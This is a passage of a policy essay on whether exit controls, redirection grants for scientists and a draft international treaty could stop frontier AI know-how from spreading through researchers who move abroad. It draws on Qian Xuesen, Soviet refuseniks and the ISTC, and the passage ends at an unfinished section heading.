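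Britain ratified the Covenant in 1976, India joined in 1979, and the United States ratified it in 1992. American courts will not normally enforce the treaty directly, because the Senate declared that its main provisions need separate legislation. China signed in 1998 but has never ratified, so Article 12 does not bind it on the mainland, although the Covenant applies to Hong Kong and Macao. Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not parties.

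China's published exit regulation comes closer to meeting the Committee's test than the reported approval requirement does. Unlike a secret list of important people, the regulation names a type of violation and normally requires written reasons.

### Qian Xuesen's five years in Los Angeles

The United States once tried to keep a scientist from taking his know-how to China. Qian Xuesen arrived from China in 1935 and became one of America's leading rocket scientists. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and in 1945 the army sent him to Germany to question Wernher von Braun, who had led development of the V-2 missile. Qian applied for American citizenship in 1949.

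In June 1950 the US government withdrew Qian Xuesen's security clearance, alleging that he had been a Communist, which he denied. He decided to return to China, but customs officers seized his luggage and immigration officers locked him up for about two weeks. The government then ordered his deportation but refused to let him go, because of what he knew. For five years he could not leave Los Angeles County without permission, though he kept teaching at the California Institute of Technology. He sailed in September 1955, after talks in Geneva at which the United States was also seeking the return of Americans held in China.

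The following year Qian became the first head of China's missile research academy. China launched its first ballistic missile, a copy of a Soviet design, in 1960, and in 1966 it tested a nuclear warhead on a missile of its own.

The usual explanation for the delay is that American officials wanted Qian's knowledge to go out of date. His knowledge of particular American projects probably did, since he had not been able to follow them after losing his clearance. But the delay did not reduce his general ability. He spent part of the time writing *Engineering Cybernetics* (1954), a textbook on control systems, and China most needed someone who could plan a missile programme and train people to run it.

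Keeping Qian in the United States for five years may also have set China back by less than five years. In late 1950 China was entering the Korean War and had no missile programme for him to lead. The Soviet Union began supplying missiles and advisers only in the late 1950s, and its help makes Qian's own contribution hard to measure.

Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had wanted to keep Qian in the country, later called the affair "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian had been trying to become an American until the government took away his work. His detention removed any chance that he would change his mind about leaving, and he never returned to the United States, even for a visit. Barring foreign staff from working on frontier models similarly risks driving them away.

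Besides Qian, the government prevented more than a hundred Chinese students with scientific or technical training from going home in the early 1950s.

### Soviet scientists and state secrets

Soviet citizens needed an exit visa to leave the country, and officials often refused one on the ground that the applicant had known state secrets. Many of those refused, known as "refuseniks," were Jewish scientists and engineers who wanted to move to Israel. Veniamin Levich, a physical chemist and corresponding member of the Academy of Sciences, applied in 1972 and left in 1978. Alexander Lerner, a specialist in control systems, applied in 1971, lost his post, and could not leave until 1988. His Moscow laboratory had employed Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of the statistical theory of machine learning.

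The controls were effective at the border. About 51,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1979, but fewer than 1,000 left in 1984, after officials tightened their policy. Those figures cover all Jewish emigrants, not just scientists, but they show that a determined state can sharply reduce emigration even when many people want to leave.

The secrecy rules were poor at identifying whose departure would be a security risk. Officials rarely told applicants which secret they were protecting or when it would expire. Some applicants had not done classified work for years, and others only had a relative who had done it. Because the rules were vague, officials could punish people for wanting to leave while claiming to protect defence work. Some scientists reportedly avoided secret institutes to keep their chance of emigrating, and some institutes avoided hiring Jews in case they applied to leave.

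The Soviet government also tried charging people to leave. A 1972 decree required emigrants with degrees to repay the cost of their education, which could come to many years' salary. The government stopped collecting these payments the next year under foreign pressure. The US Congress still passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment in 1974, which withheld normal trade terms from communist countries that restricted emigration.

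Many people still wanted to leave after twenty years of refusals, and they did once they could travel freely. Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012) describes an exodus of more than 1,000 mathematicians after the Soviet collapse, many of whom settled in the United States.

Russia kept a shorter version of the rule in a 1996 law, which lets the state restrict foreign travel for up to five years after a person's last contact with the most sensitive secrets. Officials can extend this to ten. In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), an engineer who had worked on rocket and space technology could not get a passport to visit his sick father in Germany. The European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated his right to leave. It was not convinced that stopping private trips protected any secret, since someone who wanted to pass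 on information could do so without travelling.

Video calls have made that argument even stronger, but it applies less well to tacit know-how. Although an exit control may do little to protect a method that someone can explain in one sentence, it can make it harder for a foreign laboratory to learn how an experienced team plans and debugs a large training run.

The lesson of the Soviet case also depends on what the government wants. China wants its AI researchers to do good work at home, so making them unhappy is an obvious drawback. A member of an AI agreement may only want to keep a researcher out of a laboratory abroad that the agreement doesn't cover, and it would achieve that even if the researcher sat idle for ten years. But the Covenant requires the government to weigh the researcher's lost years as well.

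### Could the United States hold the four founders?

The American government still has a version of the power it used against Qian. Under immigration regulations, officials can stop a foreigner from leaving if an enemy or potential enemy might use the person's scientific training and knowledge against American or allied defences. The person can ask for a hearing. "Foreigner" includes permanent residents, so the rule could in principle apply to both the Chinese founder and the Indian founder. It is less clear that the rule would cover a move to a country outside an AI agreement, because that country may be friendly and a commercial start-up there is not obviously part of anyone's military plans.

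To stop the two citizens, the government would have to revoke their passports, which Americans generally need to leave the country. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed the State Department to revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who had announced a campaign to expose the agency's staff abroad. The decision concerned what Agee was doing and planned to keep doing, not only what he knew. The government would have a much weaker case against two engineers who say they want to build a better chatbot in another country.

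Even a ban that survived in court would stop less than Qian's detention did. Qian needed test stands and engineers to build a missile, but the founders could stay in California, invest their $2 billion in a foreign subsidiary, and direct training runs on its chips from home. A ban would help mainly by keeping them within reach of American courts, which would make other rules easier to enforce, such as a licence requirement for sharing listed technology.

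A short exit ban could still cause some delay if the founders needed to work in person with a new foreign team. But a compulsory notice period would cause the same delay without border enforcement.

The damage would be harder to limit to four people. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* predicts that China's controls will discourage researchers abroad from coming home and push ambitious engineers to leave before they become important enough to restrict. No study has measured either effect, but both are plausible, and the United States has more to lose from them because so many of its researchers come from elsewhere. A Chinese graduate choosing between London and San Francisco would have to consider whether Britain or the United States might later refuse to let them go home. Yen urges Western countries not to become "gilded cages", but also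 notes that Chinese scientists who returned after 1949 were persecuted in the Cultural Revolution, so researchers could not fully rely on a promise of honour at home either.

Officials might also use the power for other purposes. The US government never showed that Qian was a spy, and Soviet officials used secrecy to punish people for applying to leave. An AI researcher who wanted to testify before a foreign parliament about a company's safety failures would almost certainly know sensitive information. If officials could keep their reasons secret, they could block that trip to avoid embarrassment as easily as they could block a move to a rival laboratory.

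Yen suggests milder conditions for people whose training the public has paid for, such as cooling-off periods, repayment clauses and reports on later jobs. A repayment clause is fairer than the Soviet education tax if the researcher agrees to it before taking the money, although a rich foreign company could pay the bill. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, says that "carrots are more important than sticks" in retaining talent, according to *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026).

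A better model for an AI agreement might be the system for Americans who hold security clearances. They have to report private foreign trips in advance, and their agency can object. Anyone who ignores the objection risks losing the clearance, and therefore their job, but can still leave the country. The few researchers with access to a covered developer's most dangerous methods could accept a similar duty when they take the job, and it could end a fixed time after they leave it. Officials would then learn about a planned move early enough to talk to the researcher or warn the host country. If they had evidence of something worse, they could ask a judge for a short travel ban.

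## Does paying scientists to do permitted work stop know-how from spreading?

A government can pay experts in a dangerous field to do permitted work so that they do not sell their skills elsewhere. The best-known of these redirection programmes, the International Science and Technology Center, began funding former Soviet weapons scientists in 1994. It probably made some of them less willing to work for hostile states, and it was cheap because they were so poor. Leading AI researchers are rich and have plenty of other offers, so a similar programme would achieve little today. It would make more sense if an agreement halted frontier research and left thousands of them without work.

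### How the centre chose and paid scientists

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many weapons scientists lost their jobs or most of their pay. State funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. Western governments feared that these scientists would sell what they knew to countries such as Iran, Iraq or North Korea.

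On November 27, 1992, the United States, the European Communities, Japan and Russia signed an agreement to create the centre in Moscow. The agreement had not fully entered into force by March 1994, when a protocol let the parties apply it provisionally, according to CORDIS's *Protocol on the establishment of an International Science and Technology Centre*. Its main aim was to give weapons scientists "opportunities to redirect their talents to peaceful activities", as reproduced in the National Research Council's *Agreement Establishing an International Science and Technology Center* (1996). The United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine set up a sister centre in Kyiv, which funded its first projects in 1995.

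*Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examines how the United States chose projects at both centres. A team of scientists first proposed civilian research, such as developing a cancer drug. Their own government had to approve the proposal and certify that the senior members had worked on weapons. Each funder then reviewed the proposal separately.

In Washington, officials checked whether the institute was working with Iran in sensitive fields. Scientists judged whether the research was worth doing, and the United States normally wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of the team. Other officials looked for military uses and rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. For one meeting in March 2001, the United States reviewed 148 proposals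 and found 92 acceptable, but funded only 31.

The centres paid the scientists tax-free, into their personal bank accounts. A senior weapons scientist received $20 to $22 a day, when the average Russian worker earned about $4 and the average Ukrainian about $2. Grants also covered equipment and trips to foreign conferences. The institute could receive no more than 10% of a project's cost for overheads such as heating.

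The programme grew slowly, with American money supporting only 114 senior scientists in 1994 but more than 6,800 in 1999. By the end of 2000 it had supported about 9,700 in total, or between an eighth and a third of all senior Soviet weapons scientists. The range is wide because estimates of their number ran from 30,000 to 75,000. All the funders together had supported about 21,000.

By March 2001 the United States had spent about $134 million of its science-centre budget on projects, or roughly $14,000 per senior scientist over seven years, including equipment and junior colleagues' pay. The ISTC, the centre founded in Moscow, has provided more than $1.6 billion for 4,500 projects and worked with over 80,000 experts since it began, according to its *Fact Sheet*.

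### Would the scientists have gone to Iran or North Korea?

Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, examined whether Western grants helped stop know-how from spreading. In 2002 and 2003 they surveyed more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received a Western grant, 12% had applied without success, and 38% had never applied.

The survey asked whether the scientists would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. According to the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball, 21% said they would. The share was 12% among scientists with a Western grant and 25% among the rest. These percentages don't quite fit together, because half of the respondents had a Western grant, which would make the overall share 18.5% rather than 21%, but the gap between the two groups is large either way. Scientists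 with a Western grant were also less willing to go than those with only Russian grants. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing too.

Ball concluded that "the programs work". If the grants caused the whole 13-percentage-point difference, the United States paid about $106,000 for each senior scientist who stopped considering such a move, which would be a very good price for keeping a weapons designer out of North Korea. But there are several reasons to think the true effect was smaller.

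Scientists who won Western grants probably already differed from the others. They may have had better English, more friends abroad and a higher opinion of the West, which would make them less likely to move to North Korea even without a grant. It would be fairer to compare them with scientists whose applications failed, but the survey included only about 70 of those, and they may have been weaker scientists with fewer options.

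Saying that one would consider a job is also easier than taking it, which requires persuading one's family, finding an employer and getting past the Russian security services. Other scientists may have hidden their interest because the US State Department was paying for the survey. The question was about working in one's field, so the survey would have counted a chemist who only wanted to teach in Tehran and missed a physicist who planned to stay at home and answer a foreign government's questions by email.

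The survey also missed many of the people who had designed nuclear weapons, a serious gap, because Russia's nuclear ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes. Among the scientists it reached, those with experience of weapons research were as willing to move as the others. That is mildly reassuring, but a bomb designer could expect a much better offer from Iran than an ordinary physicist could.

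### What $500 did for Soviet scientists

A private programme offers better evidence that small grants can change what scientists do. In 1993 a foundation created by the financier George Soros gave more than 26,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union $500 each, about a year's salary. Applicants qualified if they had published at least three articles in approved journals since 1988. That simple rule let the foundation pay them within four months of announcing the grants.

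It also created a natural experiment. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) compared scientists who just met the rule with those who just missed it because one of their three articles had come out in 1987. The two groups had similar careers up to that point, so any later difference probably came from the grant.

About half of the scientists just below the cutoff were still publishing between 1998 and 2002. Ganguli estimated that a grant raised this share by 40 percentage points. Grants also more than doubled the number of articles that scientists published in the first few years. The journal version, *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), likewise found that the grants kept people in science and had lasting effects.

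Outside Moscow, the grants had a large effect on whether people stayed in science, but they had no effect in Moscow, which had better-paid jobs and more sources of funding. The grants also had no significant effect on emigration overall, though they seem to have reduced it among Moscow scientists. A separate grant of $1,000 for the leading scientists' teams may have helped the leaders to emigrate by keeping them productive enough for a foreign university to want them.

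These estimates are imprecise. Many eligible scientists never applied, so meeting the eligibility rule raised the chance of getting a grant by only about 15 percentage points, and Ganguli had to scale up the differences to account for this. A simpler comparison produced few clear results on staying in science or emigrating. The study covers basic researchers, and those who emigrated mostly went to the West or Israel, so it offers no direct evidence about weapons experts considering a move to Iran. Still, it supports the idea that a small payment can keep a scientist at work when there are few alternatives, though it gives much less reason to expect this when good alternatives exist.

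### Working for the centre and for a weapons institute

The National Research Council, an advisory body to the US government, assessed the Moscow centre in *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996). Its committee visited 13 institutes and met about 100 scientists. It concluded that the centre had met its main objective and that the research was useful and of high quality. One scientist told the committee that, unlike many Russian institutions, the centre was not corrupt. Most of this evidence came from people who were receiving grants or hoped for more, so they had good reason to praise the centre.

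By March 1996 the centre was paying part of the salaries of about 12,500 scientists and engineers, not all of them weapons experts. The grants covered half of their time on average. The committee found no evidence that American money was supporting Russian weapons research. Newspapers had raised that possibility the previous year because the scientists still worked at weapons institutes. Officials at the centre said their aim had always been to make scientists less likely to sell their knowledge, not to stop all weapons work in Russia.

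That is a reasonable defence of the centre, because a Russian physicist who also works on Russian warheads has not spread know-how to another country. The same defence would be weak for a similar programme under an AI agreement that restricted research everywhere, because a researcher who spent half the week on banned work would break the agreement without leaving the country.

GAO found in 2001 that most scientists worked for the centres less than half-time. Three quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000 worked 100 days or fewer, and only 207 out of about 6,500 worked 200 days or more. Centre staff visited each project at least once, interviewed scientists in private and checked their timesheets. They caught one Ukrainian scientist who had claimed pay for time he spent in hospital, and he returned the money. But they had no right to ask what scientists did on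 other days, and they had to give the institutes 20 to 35 days' notice of visits. The project agreements did not stop scientists in Russia from working on nuclear weapons the rest of the time.

The scientists' governments also decided who could take part. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defence never submitted a proposal, so the State Department could not reach their staff, who were among the people it had most reason to worry about.

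Even a grant for peaceful work can help a weapons institute survive. The Moscow centre provided between 10% and 50% of the budget at some institutes the National Research Council visited. Without that money, an institute might have had to close a laboratory or let people go. American officials considered the risk of sustaining weapons institutes when they reviewed proposals, but they had no good way to avoid it. Closing an institute would have put its weapons scientists out of work, which was the problem the centre existed to solve.

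### The Energy Department paid many people without weapons experience

The US Energy Department ran a separate programme, the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, from 1994. The two science centres handled some of its payments, but the department chose the projects. It later required each project to have an American company as a partner, hoping the research would lead to lasting private-sector jobs.

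The department reported that it had supported more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians by April 2007. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined payment records for 97 projects with 6,453 participants. It found that 3,472 of them, or 54%, claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. Those 3,472 received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million that the projects paid to individuals. About 15% of all participants were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Under the department's guidance, at least 60% of a team should have Soviet-era weapons experience, but 58 of the 97 projects fell short.

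The auditors did not choose their projects at random, so the share across the whole programme may have differed. Some participants may also have kept quiet about weapons work. They described their own backgrounds, and the department relied on their institutes and governments to confirm what they wrote. Three officials at American laboratories said that Russian law forbade them even to ask.

Poor information was only part of the problem. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes that GAO interviewed said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. One project proposed a team of 27 people and eventually paid 152, and the auditors found no sign that the department had checked the additional people. The institutes wanted capable staff and the American companies presumably wanted a product they could sell, so neither had much reason to look for the scientists Iran would most like to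 hire. The department counted everyone it paid towards its total.

The department's figures for new jobs were also unreliable. It credited one Russian institute with 350 jobs, but the institute's officials said only 160 people had been employed, most of them part-time.

Some officials at the Livermore weapons laboratory defended paying younger scientists by arguing that older colleagues can pass weapons skills on to them. That is true, but a grant that brings a graduate into a weapons institute also gives the graduate more chance to learn those skills.

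### Russia leaves the centre

By 2007 the Russian economy had recovered, and a senior official at Russia's atomic energy agency told GAO that the Energy Department's programme was no longer relevant. The State Department had begun ending support for institutes that could pay their staff regularly and find other funding. The Energy Department had no such plan and was still running 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department thought no longer needed help. It had also started work in Libya, where American laboratories had spent 97% of the money on management and oversight.

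The ISTC reports that Russia withdrew from the Moscow centre in July 2015 and that the head office moved to Astana, Kazakhstan. A new agreement took effect in December 2017 and gave the centre a worldwide role, according to its *Strategic Roadmap*. The centre still offers training and other work to scientists with dangerous skills, and now also teaches biosafety, nuclear security and export control. Its governing board held its 83rd meeting in Armenia in October 2026. A recent document about Kazakhstan lists "AI for Science & Safety" among the areas where the ISTC could help next.

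Russia now accuses the centre of taking part in a biological weapons programme. The centre denies this and points out that Russian officials approved the same projects when Russia was a member. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the Kyiv centre and 65 other international organisations, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026). A redirection programme needs the continuing consent of both the governments that pay for it and the country where the scientists live.

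### What it would cost to redirect AI researchers

The Soviet programmes could afford to pay several times the going rate. A senior scientist paid $22 a day for 220 days a year, which the centres counted as full-time, would have earned about $4,800 a year, or about $9,000 in today's money.

AI researchers' pay varies widely and often includes shares, and some leading researchers earn far more than $1 million a year. If we take $1 million as a rough figure, paying one AI researcher would cost about as much as paying 110 Soviet weapons scientists.

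The two science centres had employed about 21,000 senior scientists by 2001, which happens to be close to the 20,900 researchers and engineers at the ten AI companies in Zeki Data's count. The table shows what it would cost to pay 21,000 people full-time for a year, including a case in which a halt to frontier research has pushed salaries down to an assumed $250,000.

| | Soviet weapons scientists | AI researchers today | AI researchers after a halt |
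|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time pay per person, in today's money | About $9,000 | $1 million (assumed) | $250,000 (assumed) |
| Cost of 21,000 people for a year | About $190 million | $21 billion | About $5 billion |
| Other jobs available | Few, and badly paid | Many, some of them better paid | Many, but mostly outside frontier research |

Rich countries could afford $21 billion a year, which is a little less than NASA's budget, but at present they would get very little for it. Nearly all of these people already have jobs they like, and most would never join a developer outside the rules. On a generous reading of the Russian survey, grants changed the minds of 13 people in every 100. At that rate, the new grants would cost nearly $8 million a year for each person whose mind they changed.

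The effect would probably be smaller than in Russia, because an employer who wanted a particular researcher could offer more money. Investors have given Discovery Loop, the start-up run by former Google AI leaders, about $28 million per employee. Much of that will presumably go on chips, but the company could still easily outbid a government grant. Ganguli's results for Moscow also support this.

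Money also does little to address the reasons AI researchers give for leaving. Some want to run their own company, and some disagree with their employer about safety. The four founders in California have $2 billion to spend on research they chose, so a grant of $1 million a year to do something else would not interest them.

Voters might also dislike the idea. In the 1990s some Americans asked why their government was paying Russian scientists while American ones were losing their jobs, and the complaint would be stronger against a programme that paid people who were already millionaires.

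Redirection might still suit a few smaller groups. Researchers at a start-up that has run out of money may need work quickly. Foreign staff may also need it if their employer must keep them off a sensitive project while it waits for an export licence. A few months' pay for safety research could persuade some of them to wait, though most would soon find a job at another company anyway.

### When an agreement stops the work

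The comparison with the Soviet collapse would be much closer if governments agreed to halt frontier training, which may be why a draft treaty to halt work on superintelligence refers to the centre. Thousands of researchers would lose their usual work in the same month, and their shares might lose most of their value. Companies in member countries could no longer hire them to build bigger models, so the best offers for their skills might come from countries outside the agreement.

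AI researchers would still be better off than Soviet scientists were. Many would have savings that could last for years, and a good engineer could find an ordinary software job. So their reason for taking a foreign offer would more often be that they missed the work, and less often that they needed the money. The National Research Council thought the Moscow centre helped partly by showing demoralised scientists that their research still mattered to someone. A grant for AI researchers might need to include interesting problems, good colleagues and monitored access to many chips.

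Governments would need scientists to check whether other countries were keeping to the halt, test existing models for dangerous behaviour and protect model weights from theft. Others could apply existing AI systems to medicine. Reviewers would have to look at each project as closely as the American officials looked at the rocket, because a grant to make medical models cheaper to train could easily produce a method that also made frontier models cheaper to train.

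Officials would also have to decide whether they wanted the researchers to keep their skills. Keeping experienced teams together might be sensible if the halt was meant to last a few years, so that they could restart the work safely. But if it was meant to last for decades, governments might prefer the know-how to fade, especially the tacit part. Grants for subjects far from frontier training would help it fade, while grants that kept whole teams working on large models would preserve it and leave a group that a government could quickly turn back to banned research.

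Choosing the right people should be easier than it was in Russia. AI companies know who worked on which training run, and those with good access records know who could see their most sensitive methods. A regulator could require each covered developer to hand over a list of these people on the day the halt began. If only people on the list could get grants, institutes could not use the money to recruit graduates, and nobody could become eligible by learning dangerous skills later. Perhaps 1,000 people would know enough to be worth a special effort. Paying them $250,000 each would cost $250 million a year, and even $1 million each would come to $1 billion.

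The contracts would need to be stricter than the Moscow centre's. A researcher who works three days a week for the programme can spend the other two advising a foreign laboratory by video call. The programme could pay only for full-time work and require researchers to report any other job, consulting or investment. Those who broke the rules would lose the grant, and the reports would help officials enforce any legal ban on working for uncovered developers. Some researchers would refuse such terms, but officials would at least learn whom to watch.

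Paying quickly would matter more for AI researchers than it did for nuclear weapons scientists. The Moscow centre funded its first projects more than two years after the Soviet Union collapsed, and scientists in the Energy Department's programme often waited between three months and a year for money they had already earned. A weapons designer's knowledge was still useful to Iran after such a delay, but an AI researcher's knowledge of the latest methods is most valuable in the first year, and a foreign company could make an offer on the first day. Governments would therefore need the money, the list and the contracts ready before the halt. They could copy the Soros foundation by paying everyone on the list for the first six months and judging individual projects after that.

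Permission to stay could be worth more to foreign researchers than the grant. The Chinese founder in the Californian example is on a work visa, and people on the most common kind normally have 60 days to find a new employer or leave the United States. If a halt closed the company, the grant would not stop the founder from having to go home, but a programme that came with a visa might, and adding the visa would cost the government almost nothing. The two American founders could stay whatever happened, so for them the grant alone would have to compete with the foreign offer.

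Paying the four to do permitted work would be much harder if they had already moved to a country outside the agreement. The Moscow centre could pay scientists in Russia because Russia had signed the centre's founding agreement and approved each project. A country that had invited the founders to build a frontier model would have no reason to let another government pay them to stop.

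## How could an AI treaty cover researchers as well as developers?

Governments could agree to ban dangerous AI research, whoever does it, and to keep track of the people able to do it. Such a ban would apply to the four founders from the day they resigned, when their company was still too small to fall under most rules for developers. But officials would have to watch thousands of law-abiding people, and the ban would lose much of its force if the founders moved to a country outside the treaty. A treaty could instead attach duties to certain jobs, as governments already do for reactor operators, senior bankers and drug company employees. Those duties would affect fewer people but would not cover small-scale research.

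### Banning research as well as large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest published design for such a treaty. It is a draft text with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Superintelligence here means AI far better than people at all mental tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and either could veto its decisions. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. They would also move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities.

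Scher and colleagues think limits on training would not be enough, because better methods let developers do more with less computing power. They cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run small enough to need no approval would match one that the agreement forbids today. It may take longer, since Gundlach and colleagues found that new methods help small runs much less than large ones. It could also happen sooner if someone made a sudden advance, which Barnett's study suggests a small group could do on chips that the agreement does not monitor.

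Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- methods of training general-purpose AI that would make models much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods of training that would let developers avoid monitored facilities or the limits on operations
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- better designs for AI chips.

Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would stay legal if it did not advance AI's general abilities. A Research Controls division would sort restricted research into controlled work, allowed under monitoring, and prohibited work.

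Members must not help with prohibited research either, "including by funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing" or supplying controlled tools and chips. The list is long because a company can split its work among countries. Suppose a British company hires an engineer in India to do prohibited research using chips in Canada. If the rules applied only to developers, India could say it had no developer to regulate, and Canada could say it was only renting out a data centre. Under the draft, Britain must stop the company from funding and supervising the work, India must stop the engineer, and Canada must stop the data centre from hosting it.

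These duties bind governments, which would each have to pass their own laws for individuals. The draft requires members to prevent prohibited research within their jurisdiction, but its articles on research don't require them to extend their criminal law to nationals abroad, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. If the Indian engineer moved to a country outside the agreement, India could argue that it had no further duty to act. Adding a one-sentence requirement like the Convention's would fix this.

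A footnote goes much further, suggesting that members might consider making it a crime against humanity for a researcher to deliberately try to build superintelligence. If they added this crime to the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court could try such cases. But the United States, China and India have not joined the court, so this would be a slow way to deal with any of the four founders.

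### Interviews, employment checks and auditors

Under Article IX, an agency in each member country would get to know researchers in fields close to the restricted ones, explain the rules to them and penalise anyone who broke them. It would also run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. For example, a researcher trying to make a medical model cheaper to train might find a method that worked for every model, and would need a way to report it without confessing to a crime.

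The draft suggests that the United States and China would not have to rely on each other's agencies, because their own officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work close to it, possibly under the supervision of the researcher's own government. They could also monitor where these people work and place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

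The provision for monitoring employment deals most directly with researchers who move. The commentary cites the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent. An earlier version, *Article IX* of If Anyone Builds It, would also have monitored researchers' "whereabouts", but the November 2025 draft dropped that word. This makes the provision much less intrusive, because a government can learn where someone works from tax records but would need border or phone data to learn where they are. However, tax records would miss a researcher who advised a foreign laboratory without pay.

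The earlier version also had an international agency conduct the interviews. Under the newer version, a Chinese official could question the Chinese founder in California, who may have parents in Beijing. An American official in the room would not make that founder feel much safer. Staff from a neutral body would be better interviewers, at least for researchers who have reason to fear one of the two governments.

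The draft also sets no end date for monitoring. Someone who left AI to teach school mathematics would still count as having "previously worked" on a restricted topic. Australia's practice of setting a period for each defence job would be fairer and would let officials concentrate on people whose knowledge was still current.

### How many people would officials have to watch?

Scher and colleagues argue that tracking is feasible because few people can advance frontier AI. The last column of the table shows how many interviews officials would have to hold each working day to see everyone once a year.

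| Group | Estimate | Basis | Interviews per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | One executive's remark | 1 to 4 |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | Names listed for six models, rounded up | 20 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | None given | 280 |
| Staff of AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Entire workforces of ten companies | 4,000 |

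Scher and colleagues reached 5,000 by first adding up the contributors listed for GPT-5 (470), Gemini 1.5 (1,135), Llama 3 (559), DeepSeek-V3 (199), Qwen3 (177) and Kimi K2 (168). They then nearly doubled the total of 2,708 to allow for Anthropic, xAI and other companies that don't publish comparable lists, so almost half of the estimate is a guess. Google's list is nearly six times as long as DeepSeek's, which may partly reflect how generously each company gives credit.

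The figure also looks too low for 2026, since Zeki Data's count for ten AI companies is about four times as high. Some of the engineers in that count have probably never worked on training a model, so officials would not need to watch all of them. But officials would have to find out what each engineer had worked on before taking anyone off the list.

The critical group is smaller, and the evidence for it is weaker. David Luan, then head of Amazon's laboratory for general AI, said in a 2025 interview that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. His figure covers people he would hire to lead an expensive project, and doesn't include everyone who might make an important discovery. For example, one of the eight people who wrote the paper that introduced the Transformer was an intern.

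The figure of 70,000 conference attendees has no stated derivation. It may count people twice if they go to two conferences, and it includes students and recruiters. It also misses company researchers who don't attend. The hardware estimate is even rougher because it includes all 263,000 Samsung employees, many of whom make phones or televisions. Scher and colleagues accept that there may be only a few thousand crucial hardware researchers, and suggest monitoring the companies instead.

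In his June 2026 paper on verification, Scher settled on tens of thousands of people as a reasonable overall figure and expected most of them to obey a ban. He informally estimated that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he called this speculative. That would leave far less illegal work to find, but officials would not know in advance who was doing it, so they might still have to interview everyone.

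### Protecting people who report secret work

Interviews work only if people tell the truth, and someone in a secret laboratory has good reason to lie. Article X is meant to make it safer for such people to come forward. Members would have to protect employees, contractors, researchers and others who report violations in good faith, along with relatives and close associates at risk because of the report. Members could not allow employers to dismiss or blacklist anyone protected in this way, and a contract that forbade the report would be void. People could report anonymously, and members would offer asylum and safe travel to those who needed to leave their country.

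The protections also forbid governments to restrict a whistleblower's movement. If a Chinese researcher reported a secret training run and the Chinese government then stopped them from leaving the country, it would be breaking the agreement. The draft therefore limits exit controls on the people a government might most want to keep.

Asylum for experts has precedents. A 1949 law let the CIA bring up to a hundred defectors and their close families to the United States each year, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not protect nuclear scientists who inform inspectors about their own government.

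Scher and colleagues left out cash rewards because governments might see them as paying citizens to betray their country. Scher's later paper is more favourable to rewards and cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards, like asylum, might encourage false reports, so the agency would have to check each claim before acting on it. Even so, such a scheme would cost little and need no surveillance of people who had done nothing wrong.

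### Searches, stings and lie detectors

The same paper lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned research, about a dozen of them aimed at people. Scher ranks whistleblowers first for finding secret projects. Governments could also collect intelligence on known experts, including their communications and financial records, and investigators could search their homes and computers. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve each search.

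Sting operations and lie detectors come near the bottom of Scher's list of methods. In a sting operation, an official would pretend to recruit for a secret project and see who accepted. The CIA routinely uses lie detectors in screening, but scientists have not shown that they are reliable. The National Research Council estimated in 2003 that a test that caught eight out of ten spies in a workforce of 10,000 would also fail nearly 1,600 innocent people. Scher thinks even a weak signal could be a reason to investigate further. An investigation might keep an innocent researcher under suspicion for months.

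Organisations that work close to the restricted fields would face other checks. Inspectors could oversee monitoring software on researchers' work computers or require the researchers to work in secure rooms without personal phones. A lighter method would be to have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no banned research was under way. Scher admits that a skilled cheat could defeat this. An agency might learn more by asking researchers to sign such a statement when they resign, because they then have less reason to protect their employer.

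Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these methods for political repression, for suppressing legitimate research or for spying more widely than the agreement required. Inspectors could also leak secrets. The danger is greatest with the list of researchers. China reportedly already chooses which AI researchers to restrict from travelling based on their importance to the country, and the agreement would require every member to keep a similar list. The treaty should at least forbid governments from using the list for any purpose outside the treaty.

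### The four founders under the draft agreement

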